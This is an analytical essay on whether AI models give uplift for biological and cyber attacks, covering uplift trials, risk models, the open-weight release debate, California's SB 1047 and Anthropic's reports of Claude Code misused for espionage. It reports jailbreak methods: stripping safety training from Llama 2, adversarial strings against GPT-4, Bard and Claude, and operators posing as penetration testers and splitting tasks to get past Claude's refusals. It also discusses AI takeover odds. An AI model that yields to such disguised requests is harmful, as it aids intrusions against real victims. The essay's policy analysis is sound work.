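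Most evidence of uplift so far concerns reading and planning, and the evidence is weakest for laboratory work. Hardly anyone has tested whether AI helps with carrying out an attack, which Götting thinks is less well understood. The 1995 Tokyo subway attack suggests that this stage matters. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo succeeded in making the nerve agent sarin, but released it so crudely that it killed 14 people when it might have killed hundreds.

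### Does the rarity of attacks make the danger small?

Several specialists think the main limit on biological attacks is that hardly anyone wants to carry one out. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that studies long-term risks, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University concluded that having the skills to use a biological weapon does not necessarily make people want to use one. If so, giving those skills to more people might change little.

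Amodei argued in a 2026 essay that people who want to cause mass death rarely know how, and that AI could give them the ability. He thought there might be many malicious people of ordinary ability, and that if killing millions became easy, "sooner or later one of them will do it."

The historical record can't settle how serious the risk is, because even a serious risk could go decades without producing a catastrophic attack. If such an attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 60% chance of none in 50 years (0.99^50). If it would kill 2.5 million people, the average toll would be 25,000 deaths a year, far more than all recorded biological terrorism has caused.

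But anyone can make an imagined disaster look important by multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. The argument is only as good as the reason for choosing 1% rather than, say, 0.001%.

### From test results to a probability

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to supply such reasons. He considered only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and broke the risk into six quantities:

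- how many people there are of each type, such as biologists with doctorates
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- what share the authorities would catch or stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to "take off" into an epidemic
- how many people would die if it did

He estimated these from past cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a survey of forecasters. He then adjusted the estimates for an AI system that could coach people through the laboratory work and help them plan an attack.

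| | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make it with the AI system | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, now | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try with the AI system | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

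Among the 20 million graduates, for example, 1%, or 200,000 people, could make the virus at present. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, there will be 0.006 attempts a year, or about one every 170 years. With the AI system, 2.2 million could make it and the rate of trying doubles, which gives 0.13 attempts a year, or about one every eight years.

Attempts by the biologists rise only from 0.009 to 0.018 a year. Most of the added risk in this model comes from people with modest training, because there are so many more of them. The model also includes the rarity argument, through its assumption that only a tiny share of people would make an attempt.

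After allowing for failed and foiled attacks, Righetti estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. These totals come from simulations that draw each quantity from a range, so they don't exactly equal the products of the central figures. They are also very uncertain. His 90% range for the chance with the AI system runs from 0.15%, his central estimate without AI, to 13%. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% without the AI system and 0.6% with it.

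The estimated relative increase in risk is more trustworthy than the probabilities with and without AI. If only a tenth as many people would attempt an attack, both probabilities are ten times lower, but AI still multiplies the risk about sevenfold. The method also makes disagreements easier to locate, since a sceptic has to say which of the six quantities is wrong.

Righetti's laboratory threshold was a randomised trial showing that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used easier tasks, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models than without. The top of the 95% confidence interval would put success with models at about 17%, a gain of about 11 points. Mid-2025 models were therefore probably well short of the threshold, but the main result alone doesn't quite rule out that they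 met it.

### What forecasters expected

The trial surprised people who study these risks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its results. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

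Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Much of the warning in 2023 came from specialists' impressions of what a chatbot could do for a novice, and this evidence is the best available check on such impressions.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or through a laboratory accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or cost at least $1 trillion. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though nearly half left their estimates unchanged. The median forecaster would put the chance at 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without.

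They didn't expect that soon. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was 7% success with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Parry and colleagues noted that models had been improving on written tests faster than most forecasters had expected, which is a reason to treat these low figures with caution.

### Novices and experts

The laboratory trial ran almost exactly two years after Amodei gave senators his two-to-three-year forecast. By then, models could answer many practical questions better than specialists, as he had expected, but they still did not enable novices to complete the laboratory work. As of early November 2026, no one appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the three-year version of his forecast remains untested.

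It is reasonable to believe that the models of 2025 gave novices a large advantage on written problems and a small one in laboratory work, probably less than 2.6-fold on a typical task, and to expect that newer models give better advice. The 2023 warnings look sound as a reason to keep testing, but premature if read as a description of what a beginner with a chatbot could do.

The evidence about experts is thinner, although most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was more dangerous than an untrained person. When Google and Anthropic had specialists try to get dangerous help from their recent models, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement. Nobody has run a trial with experts on the scale of the one with novices. Righetti thinks such a trial would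 be much harder, because skilled teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

In 2026, the American radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic had said its 2025 models were "well below" the point where they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it no longer felt able to say this of its newest models. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, judged that chatbots such as Claude had so far affected biological risk relatively little, according to enikos.gr's *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a New York Times analysis. He was more concerned about models built specifically for biology, some of which can already design viruses that have never existed in nature.

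The weapons part of the definition in President Biden's 2023 order concerned only non-experts, so a model that greatly helped a trained virologist but was little use to a beginner would not have met it.

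## Did biological risk justify restricting open-weight models?

Biological risk did not justify restricting the open-weight models of 2023. The two papers that made the fullest case for caution did not claim that it did; their arguments were about future models. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them, so it makes sense to test a model for dangerous biological abilities first and withhold it if it has them. But the evidence that a future generation of models would fail such a test was weak. Because the warning came with proposals for licensing and liability, many people who wanted safer AI took it as a plan to end open models.

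### The case against release

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued against releasing some of them. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Some future models may help people cause extreme harm, for example by making it easier for non-experts to build biological weapons.
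2. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot get them back.
3. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.
4. Release would probably help attackers more than defenders.
5. Developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in safer ways.
6. Developers should therefore keep some models closed, "at least initially", and governments should enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

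Meta had already shown how hard it is to limit access. In early 2023 it offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved, and about a week later the weights were widely available online. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model but cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants the dangerous ability has good reason to keep the old version.

Removing an open model's safeguards is often easy. Users could disable the filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Undoing a language model's training to refuse takes more work, but developers had done it to Llama 2 for about $200. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta had spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest version of Llama 2, while answering a 750-word prompt cost at most 6 cents, so people who could never afford to train such a model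 could easily run one. Open weights can also help people get past the safeguards of closed models. Researchers had used open models to find strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, also got past the refusals of GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

The claim about attackers and defenders is less certain. Publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders, because outsiders find flaws, programmers fix them and automatic updates deliver the fixes. Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to trace and rarely fixed completely. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative and expected the balance to vary between models.

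They suggested instead releasing a model in stages, letting researchers study it through an interface the company controls, or giving the weights only to people whose identity the company has checked. They admitted that a company might favour researchers it likes when choosing who may examine its model, and suggested that an independent body decide.

The release of an open-weight model can't be undone, and its safeguards can be removed. This makes releasing a dangerous model a serious mistake, but it is equally true of harmless models, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether a given model is dangerous. That depends on how much the model would help an attacker.

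After their hackathon with the altered Llama 2, Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", will spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents. Seger's group had written that such models "could" pose extreme risks. The hackathon doesn't justify the more confident claim, because it tested one existing model and had no comparison group using only the internet.

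Gopal and colleagues proposed a milder remedy than a ban. Anyone who released weights would be liable for a catastrophe involving the model and would have to carry insurance, which would be cheap if the danger was small. Defenders of open models replied that a similar rule in 1995 would have prevented nearly all open-source software. They had a point about the practical effect, since insurers have no history of claims to use in pricing the risk of an engineered epidemic, and a cautious insurer might refuse to sell the policy.

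### Following the footnotes

In November 2023 a pseudonymous online critic followed all the biology-related citations they could find in the paper by Seger and colleagues, and found no controlled evidence behind them. The critic asked whether a model would give attackers anything that was hard to find elsewhere, and whether a lack of information was what stopped them. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in materials, equipment and practice, a model that removes the remaining 0.1% hardly matters.

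Two of the cited papers described AI systems that plan chemistry experiments, one of which relied on 17 tools that human experts had designed for it. The source cited for the claim that GPT-4 could re-engineer harmful compounds was an OpenAI document describing compounds already available online. Anthropic gave no data to support its warning that an unrestricted model could speed up an attacker. The remaining sources on language models and biology were Sandbrink's paper, which left open whether chatbots taught better than a search engine, and the hour-long MIT classroom exercise. None of these sources could have shown that the danger was small, because nobody had measured what people could do without a model.

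These findings are sound. One of Seger's co-authors agreed in an online reply that the critic had made valid points about the quality of the biological literature and how strongly the paper stated its case.

The critic's claims about motives had less support. Open Philanthropy had funded many of the organisations in the chain, and the critic suspected that it was either failing to notice poor research or paying for research that would support a ban. A list of grants does not establish either. Commenters pointed out that the foundation had also funded work arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk, and one who worked for a grantee could think of only one project that the foundation had requested. The critic also claimed, after a handful of searches, that most of the alarming material was easy to find online, but this was another experiment without a control group, and the critic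 already knew what to look for.

#### "Future models"

Several readers complained that the critic was attacking a claim nobody had made. Seger and colleagues had said in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were already too risky, and were making no prediction about the next generation. But elsewhere in the paper they called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to cause extreme harm. The critic conceded having paid too little attention to the difference between present and future models, but replied that the recommendations were for now even though the factual claims were about some indefinite future.

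One of the hackathon's organisers also replied, agreeing that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk. The team had discussed adding a group with only a search engine but decided against it. The organiser thought the claim about future models still stood, because a good model is more like a cheap expert tutor than a library. Newcomers to a laboratory need help with questions like how to check that a piece of DNA has got into a cell, which people used to ask a senior student, more than with how to hold a pipette. The organiser also asked whether sceptics would bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug research in the next three to ten years, and if not, why weapons should be different.

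This is a good argument that models will become useful, and later results on written laboratory problems support it, but it is a weaker argument for restricting weights. The critic pointed out that a closed model would also answer the question about DNA, because thousands of students ask it. If the help that matters consists mostly of such answers, keeping the weights secret withholds little of it. But a company that runs a closed model can notice a suspicious pattern across many questions and close the account, which nobody can do for a model on a private computer. Neither side measured how much protection this gives against a patient attacker.

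The argument from future models also needs a test that a future model could pass. Otherwise, each experiment that fails to show the danger can be taken as evidence only that the danger has not arrived yet. Seger and colleagues partly addressed this by proposing that developers assess each model before deciding whether to release it, including what it could do after someone had altered it. But they did not say what result should stop a release.

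### Marginal risk, step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offered a method for assessing the danger. Its 25 authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which release or host open models and so had a stake in the answer. They adapted the method from computer security, where analysts describe an attack in detail before deciding how to prevent it. It was meant to measure the marginal risk of open models, compared with either existing technology or closed models.

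The table applies their six steps to the case that dominated the debate, in which a person with little training wants to make a known virus.

| Step | What to ask | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | A novice uses an open model to plan the work and correct mistakes. A state laboratory is a different case, because it already employs experts. |
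| Existing risk | How likely is the harm without open models? | Attacks have been very rare, and much of the information is public. |
| Existing defences | What already stands in the way? | Some DNA suppliers screen orders, some materials are hard to buy, and police and health agencies may intervene. |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | Neither the 2024 planning trials nor the 2025 laboratory trial found a statistically significant gain on their main measures. |
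| Ease of defending against new risks | Can defences adapt? | Stricter DNA screening works whichever model the attacker used. Nobody can repair a model already on the attacker's computer. |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer? | Better models, and the unknown number of people who want to cause an epidemic. |

The laboratory trial used closed models with their usual safety filters switched off, so it is a fair guide to what an open model of similar ability would have added.

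Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies of misuse in this way and found six of them incomplete. They gave Gopal and colleagues at least partial credit for describing the threat and the existing defences, and none for the other four steps. They added that an incomplete study cannot show by itself that open models increase the risk, though it isn't necessarily flawed.

#### Compared with what?

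The answer depends heavily on how much risk closed models would add anyway. Righetti's central estimates, from the previous section, put the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15% without AI and 1.0% with a system that could coach people through the work, an increase of 0.85 percentage points. If a closed model's safeguards prevent 80% of that increase, the yearly risk with only closed models is 0.32%, and releasing an equally capable open model adds 0.68 points. If the safeguards prevent only 20%, the risk with only closed models is already 0.83%, and the open model adds 0.17 points.

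So anyone who wants to restrict open weights has to show that the safeguards on closed models work, and in 2023 people kept finding ways around those models' refusals. The hackathon came close to measuring how much safeguards limit misuse, but its participants made their malicious purpose obvious. A real attacker would disguise that purpose and get more out of the safeguarded version of Llama 2 than the participants did.

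#### Where the method falls short

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. It can also understate the risk when releases follow one another quickly, because each developer can compare a new model with the best open model already available and find that it adds almost nothing. If every release raises the risk by 5%, ten releases raise it by 63%, even though no single developer has done anything that looks reckless. Measuring every model against the same fixed starting point, such as the internet without AI, would avoid this.

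The problem of timing is harder to fix. The method requires evidence of harm, but a release of weights cannot be reversed, so the clearest evidence may come too late to act on. People who worry most about epidemics would rather accept a mistaken restriction, because a government can lift it. Supporters of open models doubt that governments lift restrictions. Better trials would narrow this disagreement but not end it.

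Under the framework, the evidence was strong for one harm. Users were adapting open image models, which ran on a phone or laptop, to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The models made this abuse much easier than photo-editing software did for people without technical skill, and victims had already come forward, including teenage girls in a Spanish town. By the standard that the biological studies failed, this was the best-documented danger of open models, but the 2023 proposals seldom mentioned it.

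### What the objectors objected to

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published its Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's main AI research group. They accepted that people could abuse open models but denied that tight control by companies was the only way to protect society. They argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power, an objection covered in a later section. They did not mention biology, so they did not dispute the evidence of biological risk.

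Others argued for open models before anyone published an experiment on open weights and pandemics. In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and two other organisations jointly asked European lawmakers to protect open-source development in the EU's AI Act. Start-ups often defended openness on principle. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, said, "We trust people, and we trust the community", and contrasted this with leaving a powerful technology to an unelected company.

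University researchers had practical reasons to want open weights. They need a model's weights to examine its internal workings, and companies sometimes retire closed models before anyone can repeat an experiment. Some research needs a model without safety filters, for example to simulate how people behave online, including abusively. Much of the work on inspecting models for hidden aims, which Shevlane and colleagues had hoped for in May 2023, depends on access to weights. Restricting open weights would therefore have hampered some of the people best placed to study misalignment.

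Nobody counted the sympathisers these proposals lost, but two examples show whose support was at risk. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, co-wrote both the October 2023 paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues on extreme risks and the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Another of Kapoor's co-authors, Alondra Nelson, had run the White House science office for much of 2022, while it was preparing its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Both cared about what AI might do to people, but they wanted better evidence before a government restricted openness.

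Such people seem to have objected more to the proposed rules than to the claims about biology. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the hearing where Amodei testified, proposed that developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models should need approval from a licensing body and be liable for harm. Kapoor and colleagues warned that open developers would struggle to comply with a strict reading of such liability proposals, since they cannot see or prevent what others do with their models. The pseudonymous critic wrote that temporary rules, or rules that loosened when tests found no danger, would have been much less worrying, which suggests that the critic's main objection was to the rules rather than the biology.

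The biological argument was used to justify rules that would fall hardest on open developers, so its weaknesses became a reason to distrust the rules and the people behind them. One self-described supporter of open models warned others not to rely on those weaknesses, because AI was becoming useful for nearly everything and weapons were unlikely to be an exception. At least one person in the online discussion reacted differently. The co-founder of a company using AI to design drugs, who had regarded biological risk as probably the most important consideration, found the audit valuable but still leaned towards banning powerful open models until more was known.

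If the proposals had kept the same rules but emphasized loss of control instead of biological risk, they would probably have caused much the same dispute and won over few open-source developers. Loss of control is also a reason to restrict release, because nobody can shut down every copy of a downloaded model, and Seger and colleagues listed self-replication among the dangers of release.

### California's bill

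The dispute reached a legislature in February 2024, when California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in President Biden's order. At first it also covered models that performed about as well on standard tests. Before training, developers would have had to take precautions against "hazardous" capabilities, including help with CBRN weapons that could cause mass casualties. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely.

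The developer of a closed model can do this by switching off its own servers, but an open developer could not have promised it for copies on other people's computers. Opponents therefore described the bill as a ban on new open models of that size.

The sponsors narrowed the bill considerably in response. It now covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer still controlled, and developers were no longer responsible for versions that someone else had modified at great expense. The definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that people could get from other public sources. That exclusion put the critic's question about substitutes, and the central idea of marginal risk, into the bill.

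A policy writer who had attacked the first version agreed that the bill had improved greatly, but he still objected to its vague safety standards, unpredictable liability and a proposed state agency that the legislature later removed. Open developers still complained that they could face a claim of failing to take reasonable care if someone spent a modest sum removing a model's safeguards, as people had done with Llama 2.

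Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. So did academics such as Ng and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who argued that it would harm open-source work and university research. Hinton and Bengio supported it. After asking for changes, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Opinions differed among small companies. One investor in European start-ups predicted that rules like these would drive developers to places such as Dubai or Singapore, while an employee of a small Californian competitor to OpenAI thought that anyone able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training could afford a compliance team.

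Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 without disputing the danger of biological weapons. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The sponsors had added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups and open developers, but it made the first objection easier to raise.

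### From restriction to monitoring

President Biden's order had asked the Commerce Department to study open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time, but also too little evidence to rule them out permanently. It also argued that banning releases early would cut off much of the research needed to settle the question.

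The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and intervene when a model crossed one. Closed models would serve as an early warning, since an ability that appears in the best closed model will probably reach open models later. NTIA called the time between the two the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model, because afterwards the model may be impossible to remove from circulation.

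This was a sensible compromise. It accepted Seger and colleagues' point that release is irreversible and their critics' demand for evidence of marginal risk. But it depended on thresholds that nobody had set, and the officials admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. They also warned that simple measures of size go out of date. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, too small to meet the definition in Biden's order, beat a Llama 2 model with 70 billion on several tests.

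The AI Action Plan that President Trump's administration published in July 2025, after he had rescinded the order, was more favourable to open models. It left the decision to release weights to developers, told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models, and described them as a way to make American technology the standard abroad. It still addressed biological risk, calling for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, and for government testing of frontier models for national security risks. This shifted the defence from the model to the purchase of DNA, where Kapoor and colleagues thought protection might be stronger.

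### A hundred thousand deaths a year

Soon after Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He thought that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. He nevertheless advised people who, like him, worried mainly about loss of control not to campaign against such models.

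Greenblatt expected most of the 100,000 deaths a year to come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Covid-19 killed about 30 million people, and he thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A 0.1-point increase would cause 30,000 deaths a year on average, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase nearer 0.33 points, or some pandemics worse than Covid-19. He also feared that one well-publicised attack might inspire others, as mass shootings seem to. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the yearly cost would be between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large.

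He weighed this against an even larger danger, an AI takeover, which he thought was about 30% likely. Counting other causes as well, he expected AI to kill about 20% of humanity on average. Open weights might make a takeover less likely, because they let researchers outside the companies examine and retrain capable models, and because they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

A 20% toll among 8 billion people is 1.6 billion deaths, and 100,000 is one part in 16,000 of that. On Greenblatt's numbers, a year of open models would save as many lives as it cost if it lowered the expected toll by about 0.006%. If open models instead raised the toll by 0.006%, perhaps by helping more groups build powerful AI, they would do twice the harm. No one can measure effects this small, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about whether open models raise or lower the toll. It also depends on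 the 30% estimate for takeover. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely should be much more reluctant to accept the deaths, and Greenblatt said that he would be too if he expected companies and governments to handle the later risks well.

Greenblatt called the deaths "a large tax in blood" and would not campaign for release either. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and mostly worked with small ones, which would take longer to become dangerous. If so, researchers could get most of the benefit without the release of models that could help a terrorist. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time. Another reader worried about states such as North Korea, which might be unable to build a frontier model but could adapt one.

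Greenblatt's death estimate is also high compared with Righetti's, whose model implies about 12,000 extra deaths a year from an AI system that can coach people through the work. The two men were estimating slightly different things, and both numbers depend on guesses about how many people would try. Greenblatt wrote before the laboratory trial, whose results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices less practical help than his threshold assumes.

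He also thought safety advocates would suffer serious political damage if they attacked open models, which are popular, over a danger that was not their main one. He preferred to press companies to keep their own safety promises, remove virology papers from the training data of open models, and support DNA screening with serious checks on customers. He guessed that removing the data might cut the risk by half or two thirds, and that screening could eliminate most of it until models could help experts design new weapons. He expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could speed up AI research by about half or sustain themselves without human help. For someone worried about loss of control, these abilities mattered more to the decision about restricting open weights than help for an amateur biologist.

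### How much runway is left?

By September 2026 the best open models were behind the best closed ones, but not far behind. *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) gave Anthropic's newest model 58 points on an index of general ability. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, September 2026) reported that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, claimed 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro. A gap in points doesn't convert directly into months, but the best open models had probably overtaken Claude Opus 4 in general ability. That model, then 16 months old, was the first for which Anthropic felt unable to rule out significant help with biological weapons.

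That is weak evidence about virology, since a developer may have removed the relevant data from training. If the open models did learn virology, then on NTIA's reasoning it is too late to keep that level of help out of circulation, and governments would do better to focus on who can buy synthetic DNA. Governments may still have time to decide about the closed models of late 2026, whose biological abilities open models have probably not yet matched.

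## Did cyberattacks deserve more weight than biological weapons?

Cyberattacks deserved more weight than the 2023 proposals gave them, mainly in spending on defence and in counting attacks, but biological weapons did not deserve less. The worst biological attack would kill far more people and couldn't be fixed with a software update, so there was a stronger case for strict rules on releasing models because of biology. There is now much better evidence that AI helps hackers than that it helps biological attackers. But the same models help defenders find flaws in their own software, and in 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest hacking model to defenders first, which would be much harder to do in biology.

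### Why biology usually came first

The 2023 proposals usually put biological weapons ahead of cyberattacks but rarely compared the two directly, so the reasons have to be inferred. The most obvious is the size of the worst case. Covid-19 killed about 30 million people. NotPetya, malware that Russia's military released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and was among the most damaging cyberattacks on record. The White House put its cost at about $10 billion, far below the hundreds of billions that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind when they wrote about extreme risks. An attack that cut off a country's power and water for weeks would be much worse than NotPetya, but none has happened.

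Recovery is also slower in biology. Once a software company learns of a flaw, it can write a fix and send it to millions of machines within days. The first Covid vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

Defenders also seemed likely to gain more from AI in cybersecurity than in biology. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in a footnote that automated searches for software flaws could ultimately help defenders more than attackers, provided that defenders found and patched the flaws more effectively than attackers found and exploited them. Both sides look for the same flaws, and a defender who finds them first can fix the program for everyone. Knowing how to make a virus doesn't produce a vaccine in the same way. But nobody could test the condition about patching in 2023, because models were not yet good enough at finding flaws.

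### The case for putting cyber first

Cyberattackers are numerous and already active. Anthropic, only one of several large AI companies, banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. RAND researchers found 36 biological attacks by terrorists in 50 years.

A hacker also needs no laboratory. A failed experiment can set a beginner back by days, whereas a hacker who gets bad advice from a model can paste the error message back into the chat and try again a minute later. Good advice therefore produces results more quickly in hacking.

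Hacking is also easier to measure than biological attacks. Researchers can build a copy of a company's network, let a person or a model attack it from beginning to end, and see whether the attack works. Nobody can responsibly test a complete biological attack this way.

An invented comparison shows how much this matters.

| | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10,000 | 0.1 |
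| Chance that each succeeds | 1% | 1% |
| Successes a year | 100 | 0.001 |
| Cost of each success | $10 million | $1 trillion |
| Expected cost a year | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Suppose AI raises the success rate of both kinds of attack from 1% to 1.5%, adding $500 million a year to the expected cost of each. Successful cyberattacks would rise from 100 a year to 150. Chance alone would usually move the total by only about 10 (the square root of 100), so officials would notice the increase within a year. Successful biological attacks would go from one every 1,000 years to one every 670 years, and nobody would notice the change.

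An official who insists on seeing harm before acting will therefore act on cyber and neglect biology, even though the two dangers are equally large in this example. But officials can correct their mistakes about cyber more easily. The expected cost of biological attacks is $10 billion if there is 1 attempt a year and $100 million if there are 0.01, and no record of past attacks could show which rate is right. If the cyber estimate were off by that much, officials would soon find out from insurance claims and police reports.

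The equal averages also leave out how large a single loss can be, which most people care about. A rich country can absorb a hundred losses of $10 million every year, but a single loss of $1 trillion might come with millions of deaths and a collapse of public order. Someone who therefore considers an average of $1 billion a year in biological losses worse than the same average in cyber losses has a good reason to put biology first, even without evidence about chatbots.

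### What the tests found in 2023 and 2024

Meta had begun to measure cyber risk before the end of 2023. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) reported that seven language models agreed to an average of 53% of requests for help with cyberattacks. A model that agrees to help may still do it badly. In April 2024, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues tested in *CyberSecEval 2* whether models could write exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Models trained to program did better than others, but none was yet proficient.

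Meta's next round of tests, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), included an uplift trial with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half with technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a simulated break-in with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different break-in of similar difficulty with Llama 3. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining administrator access.

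Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and finished each phase about nine minutes faster. Experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished all the phases, with or without help.

Everyone worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second, so some of the novices' gain may have come from practice. Some participants ran late and rushed through the second hour to get to meetings, which would have hidden a gain. Wan and colleagues could have controlled for practice by having half the participants start with the model. They acknowledged both problems and said the trial could detect only large effects.

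They also had Llama 3 attack a Windows server on its own 85 times. It was good at identifying the services the server was running, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. They had not given it the extra tools or planning software that a skilled attacker might add. In July 2024 they wrote that there was no evidence that AI systems outperformed conventional tools and human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in real programs.

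The evidence of uplift in mid-2024 was therefore about as weak for cyber as for biology, so anyone who thought the biological trials too weak to justify putting biology first should have thought the same about cyber. The stronger reasons for giving cyber more attention, both known in 2023, were that there were many attackers and that every step of an attack took place on a computer.

### Attacks that people have carried out with AI

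In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

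The operators chose the targets. Claude then scanned the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one example, it worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude also produced false results, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

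This is good evidence that a model can save skilled attackers a lot of labour. It is weaker evidence of uplift in the sense used for the biological trials, because a state's hackers could probably have broken into some of these organisations without the model, and nobody knows how many. The group mostly used free hacking tools that anyone can download, so Claude added speed and scale more than new techniques.

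The case also shows how the developer of a closed model can help defend against attackers who use it. The operators had got around Claude's refusals by pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. But their activity passed through Anthropic's servers, and its volume gave them away. The company closed the accounts, warned the victims and used Claude to analyse the evidence.

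Smaller groups have since done similar things. A single attacker used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, and took hundreds of millions of records about citizens in under two months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases up to August 2026, describes people the company linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. They had searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords left in the code. One of them broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

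Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how common such attacks are. ShinyHunters was also stealing data on a large scale before it had AI. Still, Anthropic found no hacking on its strongest models. The attackers used its ordinary ones, so restricting only the strongest model would not have prevented any of these thefts.

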